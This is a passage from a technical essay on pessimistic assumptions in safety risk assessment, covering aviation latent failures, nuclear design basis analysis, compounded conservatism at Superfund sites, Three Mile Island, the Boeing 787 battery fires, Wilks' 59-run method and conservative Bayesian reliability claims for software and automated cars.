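The probability that the standby has failed grows by about 10⁻⁵ with each hour. By the end of the interval it is 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³, and the probability of losing both channels on the last flight before the test is

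10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸.

On the first flight after a test the risk is far smaller, and the average over all hundred flights is about half the final value, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. Either way, the design that once beat the target by a factor of ten now misses it. More frequent tests would help:

| Hours between tests | Probability that the standby has failed by the end | Loss of both channels, last flight before the test | Loss of both channels, average flight |
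|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The FAA's procedure for calculating an average probability adds up the probabilities for each flight and divides by the number of flights, which gives the figures in the last column. Its worked example of latent failures uses a simpler and more pessimistic method, multiplying the failure rate by the full interval between tests. With this method the airline has to test every 10 hours instead of every 20.

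A separate rule limits the hidden failure itself. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, for example by adding a monitor that reports them. For one that remains, an accepted method is to keep the product of its failure rate and its exposure time at or below 1/1000. The standby, tested every 100 hours, is exactly at this limit. To bring the loss of both channels down to 10⁻⁹, the other channel would then have to fail no more often than

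10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is ten times better than it manages. If its rate has to stay at 10⁻⁵, the probability of the hidden failure must come down to 10⁻⁴ instead, and mechanics have to test the standby every 10 hours. There is a limit on the visible failures too. Once a latent failure is present, those that would complete the catastrophe must together have a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.

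A design can meet the overall target and still fail these limits. The FAA's example has seven combinations of failures that would each cause a catastrophe, on flights of 2.5 hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. Five of the combinations consist of a latent failure and one other failure, and three of those five do not meet the limits. In one of the three, the latent failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 × 10⁻³. The other failure has a rate of only 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the pair contributes just 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The manufacturer still has to shorten the interval between checks or redesign the part, because the limit on the latent failure applies however rare the other failure is.

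Such pessimism can be temporary. If a manufacturer has little data on the standby and assumes a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the standby needs a test about every 3.3 hours to keep the probability of a hidden failure at 10⁻⁴. The FAA allows the manufacturer to use in-service data to relax the assumption. If the rate turns out to be 10⁻⁵ per hour, the interval between tests could grow to 10 hours.

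### Six levels of treating uncertainty

A pessimistic figure is one of several ways to treat uncertainty. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguished six levels of treatment, numbered 0 to 5, and discussed when the more elaborate ones justify their cost. The last column of the table applies each level to the original two-channel example, in which both channels work at take-off, and uses the earlier lognormal distribution for the failure rate at levels 4 and 5.

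| Level | What the analyst produces | Two-channel example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards | Both channels can fail |
| 1 | The worst case, whatever its probability | Both channels fail and the aircraft is lost |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight |
| 3 | A best estimate | 10⁻¹⁰ per flight |
| 4 | One distribution that merges randomness with lack of knowledge | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, averaged over the possible rates |
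| 5 | A family of distributions that keeps the two apart | 90 per cent confidence that the probability lies between 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight |

A worst-case analysis is enough when the decision does not depend on probability. If a town would refuse any chemical store that could kill a thousand people, it only needs to know whether such an accident is possible. In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a Lund University thesis, Abrahamsson (2002) doubts that worst-case analysis is often of much practical use, because someone can always imagine a still less likely event that would make the outcome worse. The single-failure rule avoids this problem by setting in advance how much the analyst must assume.

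Engineers more often use a plausible upper bound, the worst they can reasonably expect. Abrahamsson describes this as by far the most common approach in many engineering disciplines. Fire safety engineers, for instance, test the plans of a public building against a few severe "design fires". In the two-channel example, the rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is the 95th percentile of the distribution, and because both channels share that rate, 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the 95th percentile of the result. In most assessments, though, the analyst picks pessimistic values for many different inputs by judgement, and nobody knows which percentile the result represents.

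That is tolerable when the only question is whether a design passes, but it makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose one hazard has a mean frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and an upper bound of 7 × 10⁻⁶, while a second has a mean of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and an upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶. An owner who can remove only one and compares their upper bounds would remove the first, but removing the second would prevent more accidents on average. Paté-Cornell pointed out more generally that ranking risks by their upper bounds can give a different order from ranking them by their means.

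Best estimates rank risks better but include no allowance for error. The two probabilistic levels describe the error if the analyst can supply the distributions, but they take more work. Paté-Cornell thought a full analysis was most helpful for complex problems and did not regard the highest level as a standard for everyone. People have long made sound decisions about risk without quantifying uncertainty.

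### Pessimism in nuclear design basis analysis

Aviation certification mixes several of these levels, since the single-failure rule disregards probability while the 10⁻⁹ target depends on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in all five fields it compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Each field combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with a probabilistic assessment of the remaining risk.

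The nuclear industry assigns these jobs to separate analyses. A plant's design basis is the set of events, with their magnitudes, that it is designed to withstand. In Britain, design basis analysis tests the plant's protection against those events roughly as follows:

1. Analysts identify the faults that could start an accident and estimate how often each will occur. For faults inside the plant they use best estimates. For natural hazards such as earthquakes they use conservative frequencies, mainly because data on the most extreme events are poor.
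2. They assume that the plant is in the worst state that its rules normally permit, with equipment out of service for maintenance, testing or repair.
3. They follow the accident step by step and calculate the dose to workers and the public, with enough pessimism to cover the uncertainty.
4. They compare the dose with a threshold, for example 20 mSv for a worker. A higher dose brings stricter requirements for safety measures.

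The doses of 15 and 60 mSv fall on either side of that threshold, so what the operator has to build can depend on which one the analyst uses. If the analyst used the best estimate, the plant might lack protection against an accident that had a substantial chance of causing a dose above 20 mSv.

A probabilistic risk assessment, by contrast, shows which accidents contribute most to the plant's total risk. Severe accident analysis examines what would happen in accidents worse than those the plant was designed for. According to the Safety Directors Forum, both should normally use best estimates. A simple formula for a worker's annual risk of death shows why this matters for the probabilistic analysis. The analyst multiplies the dose in sieverts by 0.05 deaths per sievert and by the accident's yearly frequency. For an accident expected once in a thousand years, a dose of 60 mSv gives

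0.06 × 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

and one of 15 mSv gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the best estimate for a different accident is 10⁻⁶ per year, the pessimistic dose puts the wrong accident at the top of the list. Analysts nevertheless often carry the doses from the design basis analysis into the probabilistic one, because it saves them a second calculation.

Even design basis analysis does not require every input to be pessimistic. The dose from an airborne release depends on a dozen or so factors, including the amount of material, the weather, people's breathing rates and what they eat. Using pessimistic values for all of them would produce an absurdly high dose. The Safety Directors Forum suggests setting two inputs at about their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means, a rule it adapted from a bulletin by Kamiar Jamali of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The Forum even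 considers an optimistic input defensible if the calculation as a whole remains conservative.

Percentiles don't help when analysts are unsure what the material is. In one of the Safety Directors Forum's examples, a store contains old waste drums with almost no records. One drum leaked, and a sample of the leak contained uranium and no plutonium. A scanner had registered plutonium in every drum, including that one, but engineers knew that uranium could cause false plutonium readings. A gram of plutonium inside the body gives roughly the same dose as a million grams of uranium. The Safety Directors Forum would let the analyst treat the leaking drum as uranium, but would have them assume that the plutonium readings for all the others are real, even though those readings are quite likely false and the assumption makes the assessment harder.

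In an alternative method for nuclear power plants, known as "best estimate plus uncertainty", analysts add the allowance for error at the end of the calculation. They model the accident as realistically as they can and work out how far off the result might be. As *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* explains, they then increase the result by the possible error before comparing it with the safety limit. If the limit is 20 mSv, a best estimate of 15 mSv would pass with a possible error of 4 mSv but fail with one of 10 mSv. With this method, a reviewer can see the size of the allowance, which is seldom possible when analysts spread it across the inputs. The allowance still covers only the errors that the analysts thought to include.

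## When pessimistic assumptions compound or mislead

When analysts add an allowance for error to each of many inputs, the combined allowance is often much larger than they intended. The Safety Directors Forum illustrates this with three of the inputs to the dose from an airborne release: the amount of material, the fraction that escapes and how much of that the filters remove. If an analyst sets each input ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate (10 × 10 × 10).

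### How quickly the margin grows

Each factor of ten may be sensible by itself. Suppose the three inputs are independent and lognormal, and the 95th percentile of each is ten times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for each input has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low on any one of them. But the true dose would exceed the assessed one only if the inputs were unusually high together, which is much less likely.

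Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and makes the effect easy to calculate. Let σ be the standard deviation of each input's logarithm, and z the number of standard deviations between the median and the chosen percentile (1.645 for the 95th). For n inputs:

1. The pessimistic values put the logarithm of the result nzσ above its median.
2. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the result's logarithm is only σ√n.
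3. The assessed value is therefore nzσ ÷ σ√n = z√n standard deviations above the median. Its percentile is Φ(z√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With three inputs, z√n is 2.85, which puts the assessed dose at the 99.8th percentile. The true 95th percentile is 10^(√3), or about 54, times the median, so an analyst aiming for it would overshoot by a factor of more than 18.

| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Assessed value ÷ median | True 95th percentile ÷ median | Chance that the true value exceeds the assessed one |
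|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 170 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1,450 | 1 in 10 million |

Since σ cancels out, the last column holds for any spread that all the inputs share. If one input is much more uncertain than the rest, it dominates the result and the compounding is weaker. If the inputs always rise and fall together, as they did for the two channels with one shared failure rate, there is no compounding. If the channels' rates had been independent, the 95th percentile for losing both would have been about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

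Bogen (1994) pointed out in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* that multiplying independent inputs, each set at a given upper percentile, produces a result at a higher percentile, an effect also called "creeping safety". Jamali (2015) adds in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* that the result becomes extreme faster than expert analysts tend to expect, and recommends using the mean of each input instead. In Jamali's example, the mean of one input is 2.7 times its median and lies at the 76th percentile, while the mean of the product is 19 times its median and lies at the 89th. Using means therefore gives a more conservative estimate as uncertainty accumulates, without anyone having to choose a margin.

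The Safety Directors Forum's compromise sets two inputs at their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. Here it would give a result 266 times the median. That result falls at the 98.9th percentile and is still about five times the true 95th percentile value, so the rule errs on the side of caution when the inputs are this uncertain.

Some analysts assume the worst for everything instead of using percentiles. *A Novel Approach to Realistic Conservatism in Nuclear Criticality Safety Analysis* (Hayes, 2021) describes this practice in work to prevent accidental chain reactions. Analysts may simultaneously assume the maximum mass of pure fissile material, ideal conditions for slowing neutrons, full reflection of escaping neutrons and no neutron absorbers.

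### Unnecessary equipment and new hazards

The Safety Directors Forum describes an example based on a real case from the British nuclear industry. Analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the site installed an interlock to keep the door shut whenever its detector picked up dangerous gamma radiation. When staff tested it by bringing real fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the fuel's radiation was too weak to trip it or to be of real concern.

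Another site processed a radioactive liquid that generates its own heat. The designers fitted a tank with four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected, and apparently gave little thought to overcooling. In operation the liquid became too cold, so staff took two coils out of use and ran the other two at low flow. They also wrote an instruction for bringing an idle coil back into service. If the idle coil had developed a leak, radioactive liquid could have filled it and flowed beyond the shielding when staff restarted it. A periodic safety review found the problem before this happened, and the site withdrew the instruction. The designers had treated more heat as the unsafe direction, but too little heat could also be hazardous.

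Some pessimistic assumptions begin as unanswered questions. At a store for self-heating packages, safety analysts asked specialists whether the packages would release radioactive material if the ventilation failed. After four weeks, the specialists replied that they could not prove a release was impossible. The analysts then assumed there would be a release, and several weeks later concluded that the store needed an extra fan with a separate electricity supply and its own generator. It would also need strict operating instructions, restrictions on fan maintenance and an emergency procedure for staff to practise every year.

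The analysts went back to the specialists only at that point. The thermal study had been small. It left out heat conduction, assumed that nobody would ever restore the cooling, and did not examine in detail the temperature at which the packages would release anything. A fuller study showed that no release could reasonably occur. The initial assumption was defensible while nobody knew the answer, but the analysts built weeks of work on it before checking whether a better answer was available.

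One operator routinely calculates both a worst-case dose and a best estimate. For doses from material inside the body, the two differed by a factor of around 200. Reviewers found so many pessimistic assumptions in the best estimate that they considered it conservative enough by itself.

Overly pessimistic assumptions can make people less safe. Extra inspections expose maintenance workers to radiation to reduce a risk that may be mostly a product of the assumptions. A complicated safety case can also delay dismantling an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place longer. Even a large margin can run out if analysts cite it to dismiss one unexpected finding after another without keeping track of how much is left.

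The Safety Directors Forum advises analysts to look hard for excessive pessimism when a dose comes out slightly above a threshold, for example between 20 and 40 mSv when the limit is 20 mSv. The advice is sensible, but analysts who search only when they dislike the answer will remove pessimistic assumptions more often than optimistic ones.

### Measured compounding at hazardous waste sites

The best figures on compounding in practice come from Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The EPA's stated aim was that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal (in effect, the 90th to 95th percentile). Burmaster and Harris argued in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that the EPA's guidance combined so many conservative assumptions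 that the resulting clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency intended.

Viscusi and colleagues (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, recalculated the risks at 141 sites using mean values for the concentration of contaminants, the length of exposure and the amount people swallow. The EPA's conservative values gave risks 27 times as high, the same result as multiplying three inputs that are each three times their mean. Using the means would have moved more than 40 per cent of the sites that required a clean-up into the range where the EPA could decide whether to do one. The comparison does not show which estimate was closer to the truth, because that would require a count of actual cancers.

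Some evidence suggests that the EPA's estimates were too high. In the late 1980s, the agency was reconsidering its risk figures for several substances, including arsenic, dioxin and the solvent methylene chloride. According to *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, an article in the magazine Resources, every reevaluation proposed by that time lowered the figure, generally by about a factor of ten.

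Assumptions about who is exposed can matter as much as numerical ones. If houses could feasibly be built on a site, the EPA's analysts assumed that people would live there one day, however unlikely that was. In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (1997), Viscusi and Hamilton examined 145 sites with some cancer risk, of which 126 exceeded their risk cut-off for a clean-up. Without the hypothetical future residents, the number fell to 86 and the total clean-up cost fell from about $2.0 billion to $1.6 billion. They estimated that cleaning up all 145 sites would prevent 731 cancers over thirty years, compared with 710 if only the 86 were cleaned up.

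The large saving appears to do little harm to health partly because 652 of the 731 cancers came from a single site in Sunnyvale, California. At the other sites combined, the smaller programme would prevent 58 of 79 cancers. Viscusi and Hamilton also counted cancers only among people exposed under current land use, so their totals could not include the future residents whom the EPA's assumption would protect. Part of the result therefore follows from how they set up the comparison.

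*The Superfund Debate*, a review in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, objects to counting cancers in the whole population because this gives little weight to a serious risk that falls on only a few neighbours of a site. The EPA instead calculated the risk to one potentially exposed person, however many such people there were. Better estimates of the inputs would not settle whether the programme should reduce the population's risk or the individual's.

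### The large pipe break and Three Mile Island

The pessimistic assumptions discussed so far mostly added expense or effort, but such assumptions can also draw attention away from a more likely accident. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the reactor lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced some of the plant's unpreparedness to how regulators and the industry had chosen which accidents to study.

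They had asked what the worst equipment failure could be, and had extensively analysed accidents such as the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe. The Commission found that they came to believe they need not worry much about smaller accidents if a plant could survive such a break. But a large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while a small leak may develop slowly and leave much of the response to the operators. At Three Mile Island the equipment failures were much less dramatic than those they had analysed, but the failures confused the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. The large break was the worst case for the speed and size of the leak, but it was of little use for predicting what people would do.

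Roger Mattson, a senior official at the NRC, told the Commission that the industry had thought of operators as "a force for good", so leaving them out of an analysis seemed conservative. But if operators sometimes make an accident worse, an analysis that leaves them out is more optimistic than one that includes their mistakes.

The same focus affected preparations for hydrogen, an explosive gas that forms when very hot fuel reacts with steam. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC agreed that hydrogen would not reach significant levels in the containment building until weeks after a large pipe break. The Commission reported that in the actual accident the reactor produced a significant amount within ten hours, and the people in charge were not ready for it.

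*Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, written by one of the commissioners, says that engineers had known about, analysed and predicted this type of small leak before the accident, but agrees that it needed more emphasis in analysis and planning. Analysts who focused on large breaks had therefore considered small leaks too, but gave them too little attention given that they were likely to happen much more often.

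### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 at a gate in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the plane made an emergency landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment of the battery in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

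Boeing had classed a battery fire as catastrophic. It concluded that only overcharging could cause one, and required the design to keep the probability of overcharging to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It treated a short circuit inside a cell as less serious, because it expected the damaged cell to vent smoke without setting off the cells next to it. In Boston, a short circuit overheated one cell and the heat spread to the other seven.

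Boeing's expectation was based largely on one test in 2006, in which the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail into a cell of a preproduction battery. The cell vented and the others did not. The test took place at the normal temperature of the battery's compartment, about 10 to 15 °C, but the battery's limit was 70 °C. The battery was also ungrounded, although it would be grounded on the aircraft. After the incidents, the NTSB and a testing company repeated the nail test on an ungrounded battery at 70 °C, and all the cells overheated. Japanese investigators tested three more batteries. Overheating spread in the two they had grounded but not in the third.

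Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Fires from this cause would stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour only if no more than one venting in a hundred spread. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 tests without any spread, rather than the single test Boeing relied on, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05.

The estimated rate of venting was wrong too. GS Yuasa had based it on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed, but the NTSB found no documented comparison between industrial conditions and those on an aircraft. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more venting events in that time was about 1 in 70,000.

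The strict limit on overcharging gave no protection against a fire that started another way. The NTSB criticised Boeing for neither stating nor justifying its assumption that overheating would not spread from cell to cell. Boeing had used a draft of the FAA's guidance, which already called for extra conservatism in such cases. The NTSB concluded that Boeing should therefore have included possible spreading in its analysis. Reviewers would then probably have required more tests or a design that could withstand the loss of all eight cells. After the incidents, Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft.

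### Should analysts avoid conservatism?

Terje Aven, a researcher in risk analysis, thinks analysts should use their best judgements throughout instead of pessimistic assumptions. In *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments* (Aven, 2016), he acknowledges that pessimistic assumptions are useful in practice, because a calculation that meets the safety criterion even with pessimistic inputs strongly supports the belief that the real risk meets it too. But decision-makers often need to compare options, and unequal amounts of pessimism distort the comparison, as Paté-Cornell had also argued about upper bounds. Aven also wants analysts to test how much the result changes with the assumptions and to state how strong the knowledge behind each probability is.

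In the two-channel example, an analyst following this advice might report a best estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, show that it rises to about 10⁻⁷ if one failure in a hundred affects both channels, and say that the evidence for independence is weak. This is much more informative than a single pessimistic number. Someone must still decide whether the system passes, because the first figure passes and the second fails by a factor of a hundred. Under the conservative approach, the analyst makes that decision when choosing the inputs.

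*Perils of Prudence*, an earlier critique of the EPA's cancer assessments, argues that when risk assessors make a long series of prudent assumptions, choices about values and policy look technical, and the public cannot easily hold anyone accountable for them.

One defence of conservatism is that a false assurance of safety does far more harm than a false alarm. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, risk analysts believe this while recognising that false alarms also harm society. The Safety Directors Forum also defends conservatism because of cliff-edge effects, in which slightly worse conditions cause much greater damage. An earthquake slightly stronger than the one a building was designed for will probably damage it gradually, but a tsunami slightly higher than a protective wall could be catastrophic. An analyst who considered only a best estimate just below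 the top of the wall would miss this danger. Sensitivity analysis could reveal it if the analyst tested a high enough wave.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, since the Safety Directors Forum reserves deliberate pessimism for design basis analysis. Aven's argument is strongest for comparisons. For a pass-or-fail decision near a possible cliff edge, a pessimistic value seems the better default, especially if analysts also report the best estimate so that others can see the margin.

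### Best estimate plus uncertainty

The nuclear industry's alternative, "best estimate plus uncertainty", became practical only gradually. Early licensing calculations combined conservative computer models with conservative inputs, mainly because the physics was hard to model, computers were slow and data were scarce. According to D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, many countries moved towards realistic calculations with a separate evaluation of uncertainty as experiments and models improved, particularly for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. The current edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, covers conservative, best-estimate and combined approaches.

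In the method's usual form, the analyst must show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the possible results meet the safety limit, which is known as the 95/95 criterion. For a loss of coolant, the result might be the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding, which US rules limit to about 1,200 °C. A computer commonly draws the inputs at random, as in the earlier two-channel calculation, but simulates the accident only 59 times. The analyst then compares the highest of the 59 temperatures with the limit.

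The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do so is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

This is just under 5 per cent, whereas 58 runs would give 5.1 per cent. The analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the highest result is at or above the true 95th percentile. Engineers call this Wilks' method, after the statistician Samuel Wilks.

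The required number of runs is the same for three uncertain inputs as for three hundred, and it does not depend on the shape of their distributions. Random draws also avoid the compounding that comes from setting every input high. In the three-input example, the highest of 59 results would typically be about 240 times the median, compared with 1,000 times for the fully pessimistic calculation. That is well above the true 95th percentile of 54 times the median, because the highest value in a small sample varies a lot. Analysts who can do 93 runs may use the second-highest result instead, which meets the same criterion and is usually closer to the 95th percentile.

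The guarantee applies to one set of runs. If the true 95th percentile is slightly above the limit, the plant should fail, but a set of 59 runs will wrongly pass it about 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who discarded every failed set and tried again would have an even chance of a pass by the fourteenth attempt.

Analysts who rely on random runs alone cannot practically use this method to show that a system meets aviation's numerical targets. Showing that no more than one result in a billion exceeds a limit would take about three billion runs, just as demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours of testing. The nuclear criterion is much less demanding because it applies to the outcome of an accident that the analyst assumes has happened.

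Running more simulations would not correct a badly chosen distribution, computer model or accident scenario. Before Three Mile Island, 59 simulations of a large pipe break would have given a better estimate of the effects of such a break, but none would have included a stuck valve or an operator who turned down the emergency cooling.

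## Conservative Bayesian inference

The 59-run method requires the analyst to give every uncertain input a full probability distribution, and often nobody can justify the distribution's exact shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that a program has no design faults, and then calculates the worst result that any distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

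In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor starts with a "prior" distribution, which describes their beliefs before a test, and uses the test results to update it to a "posterior" distribution. If the system never fails in the test, the results may do little to correct a badly chosen prior, and a distribution shape that the assessor picked for mathematical convenience can determine the posterior.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright (2011) set out to test an informal argument they had seen in real safety cases. One case was the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its computer-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it had to act (10⁻⁴ per demand). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this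 figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would do, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the computers. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as if it were true, but nobody had worked out how much confidence in the stronger claim this would take.

### The worst case before operation

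Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure per demand is at most p, and is unwilling to say anything more. The probability of failure on the next demand is an average over all the values the assessor considers possible. The worst prior makes this average as high as it can be:

1. The assessor's confidence, 1 − x, covers the values from 0 to p. The worst prior puts all of it at p.
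2. The remaining doubt, x, covers the values from p to 1. The worst prior puts all of it at 1, which means a system that always fails.
3. The average is then x + (1 − x)p.

To get from a claim of 10⁻⁴ to a usable 10⁻³, the assessor needs

x + (1 − x) × 10⁻⁴ ≤ 10⁻³,

so x can be at most about 9 × 10⁻⁴, which means 99.91 per cent confidence. With 99 per cent, the worst case is about 0.01, a hundred times the claim. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the result was too conservative to be useful without evidence from operation.

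An assessor may be able to rule out a system that always fails. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider 99 per cent confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹, with a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong. For a new aircraft type, the risk on the next flight could then be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

ten thousand times the claim. The 1 per cent doubt dominates the total, as it did in the two-channel example, so strengthening the claim to 10⁻¹² at the same confidence would make practically no difference.

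### Adding failure-free operation

Operation without failures improves the result considerably, especially if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults at all. Let 1 − x be the confidence that it is fault-free, and suppose that if it does have faults, it fails with probability q per demand. After n demands without a failure, the probability of failure on the next one is

xq(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − x) + x(1 − q)ⁿ].

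The factor (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the n demands. The assessor does not know q, so they look for the value that makes the result largest. With x = 0.1, the results are:

| q, if the system is faulty | Before operation | After 10 failure-free demands | After 1,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | practically 0 |
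| 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Before operation, the worst possibility is a system that always fails. A single success rules this out, so an assessor who kept this as the prior would conclude after one successful demand that the system was certainly fault-free. After 1,000 demands without failure, the worst q is close to 1/1,000. A system with a much higher q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a much lower q adds little risk. The exact maximum risk is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, at q = 0.00104, which agrees with the figure Bishop and colleagues give.

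Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that spreading the doubt over many values of q cannot make the prediction worse. Any spread can be replaced with a single q that has the same chance of surviving the past demands. With a spread, a record without failures shifts belief towards the more reliable possibilities, which improves the prediction. No such shift is possible with a single q, so the prediction is at least as bad.

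When the doubt is small, the worst case is roughly

0.37 × x/(1 − x) ÷ n.

The worst case is inversely proportional to the number of failure-free demands. For software whose failure would be catastrophic, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that it has no faults would need about 39 million failure-free flights to reduce the worst case to 10⁻⁹ per flight. The thousand-aircraft fleet from the earlier example would take thirteen years of passenger flights to complete them. Starting with 99 per cent confidence reduces the number to 3.7 million.

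Without some belief that the system is free of faults, the worst-case failure probability can never fall below the original claim. If an assessor is only 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the worst case is 0.0105 before operation and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands, but it never falls below 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple, formally verified program may be entirely correct than putting a number on their belief in some tiny failure probability. Belief in fault-freeness makes sense for design faults, but not for hardware that wears out.

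A fault-free system also never fails, so the assessor's starting confidence that the system is fault-free is a lower limit on the chance that it survives any period. Suppose a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of some safety system. The chance of another year without a failure is at least about 83 per cent if the assessor started with 50 per cent confidence, and at least about 97 per cent if the assessor started with 90 per cent.

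### Automated vehicles

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to tests in which some failures occur and applied it to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile in 2013. The classical formula, which the RAND Corporation used in a widely cited study, requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car is at least as safe as a human driver.

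Zhao and colleagues assumed that the developers had aimed for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that the assessor was already 90 per cent confident that they had succeeded. The worst prior puts this 90 per cent exactly at the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. The starting odds are therefore 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The required distance is

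ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

An assessor with only 10 per cent confidence at the start needs 476 million miles, far more than the classical method requires.

The starting belief accounts for almost all of the reduction in test miles, since the 69 million miles only have to double the odds that the goal is met. An assessor who began with 95 per cent confidence that the goal is met would need no test miles. But the assessor could not support a claim stricter than the goal, however many miles were driven, having stated no belief about lower rates.

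Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the true rate cannot be lower than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. This floor hardly matters if the test has no fatalities, but it matters a great deal after one, because the worst prior then puts the favourable 90 per cent at the floor. A fatality would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the car being safe. Supporting a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ then takes 3.9 billion miles, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. With a floor of 10⁻²⁰, the same formula would give about 6.7 billion. The assessor therefore needs a good argument for the chosen floor.

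Without a floor, one failure can destroy the whole argument. If an assessor's case depends on the system being free of faults, a failure proves that it has faults, and the case sets no limit on how bad they are. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product that seemed practically immune to design faults fails because of one, engineers normally withdraw it and correct the fault, and the corrected product needs a new assessment.

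### Where the starting confidence comes from

The result is only as reliable as the assessor's figure of 90 per cent. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that software experts work on comparatively few products and rarely learn the products' true failure probabilities.

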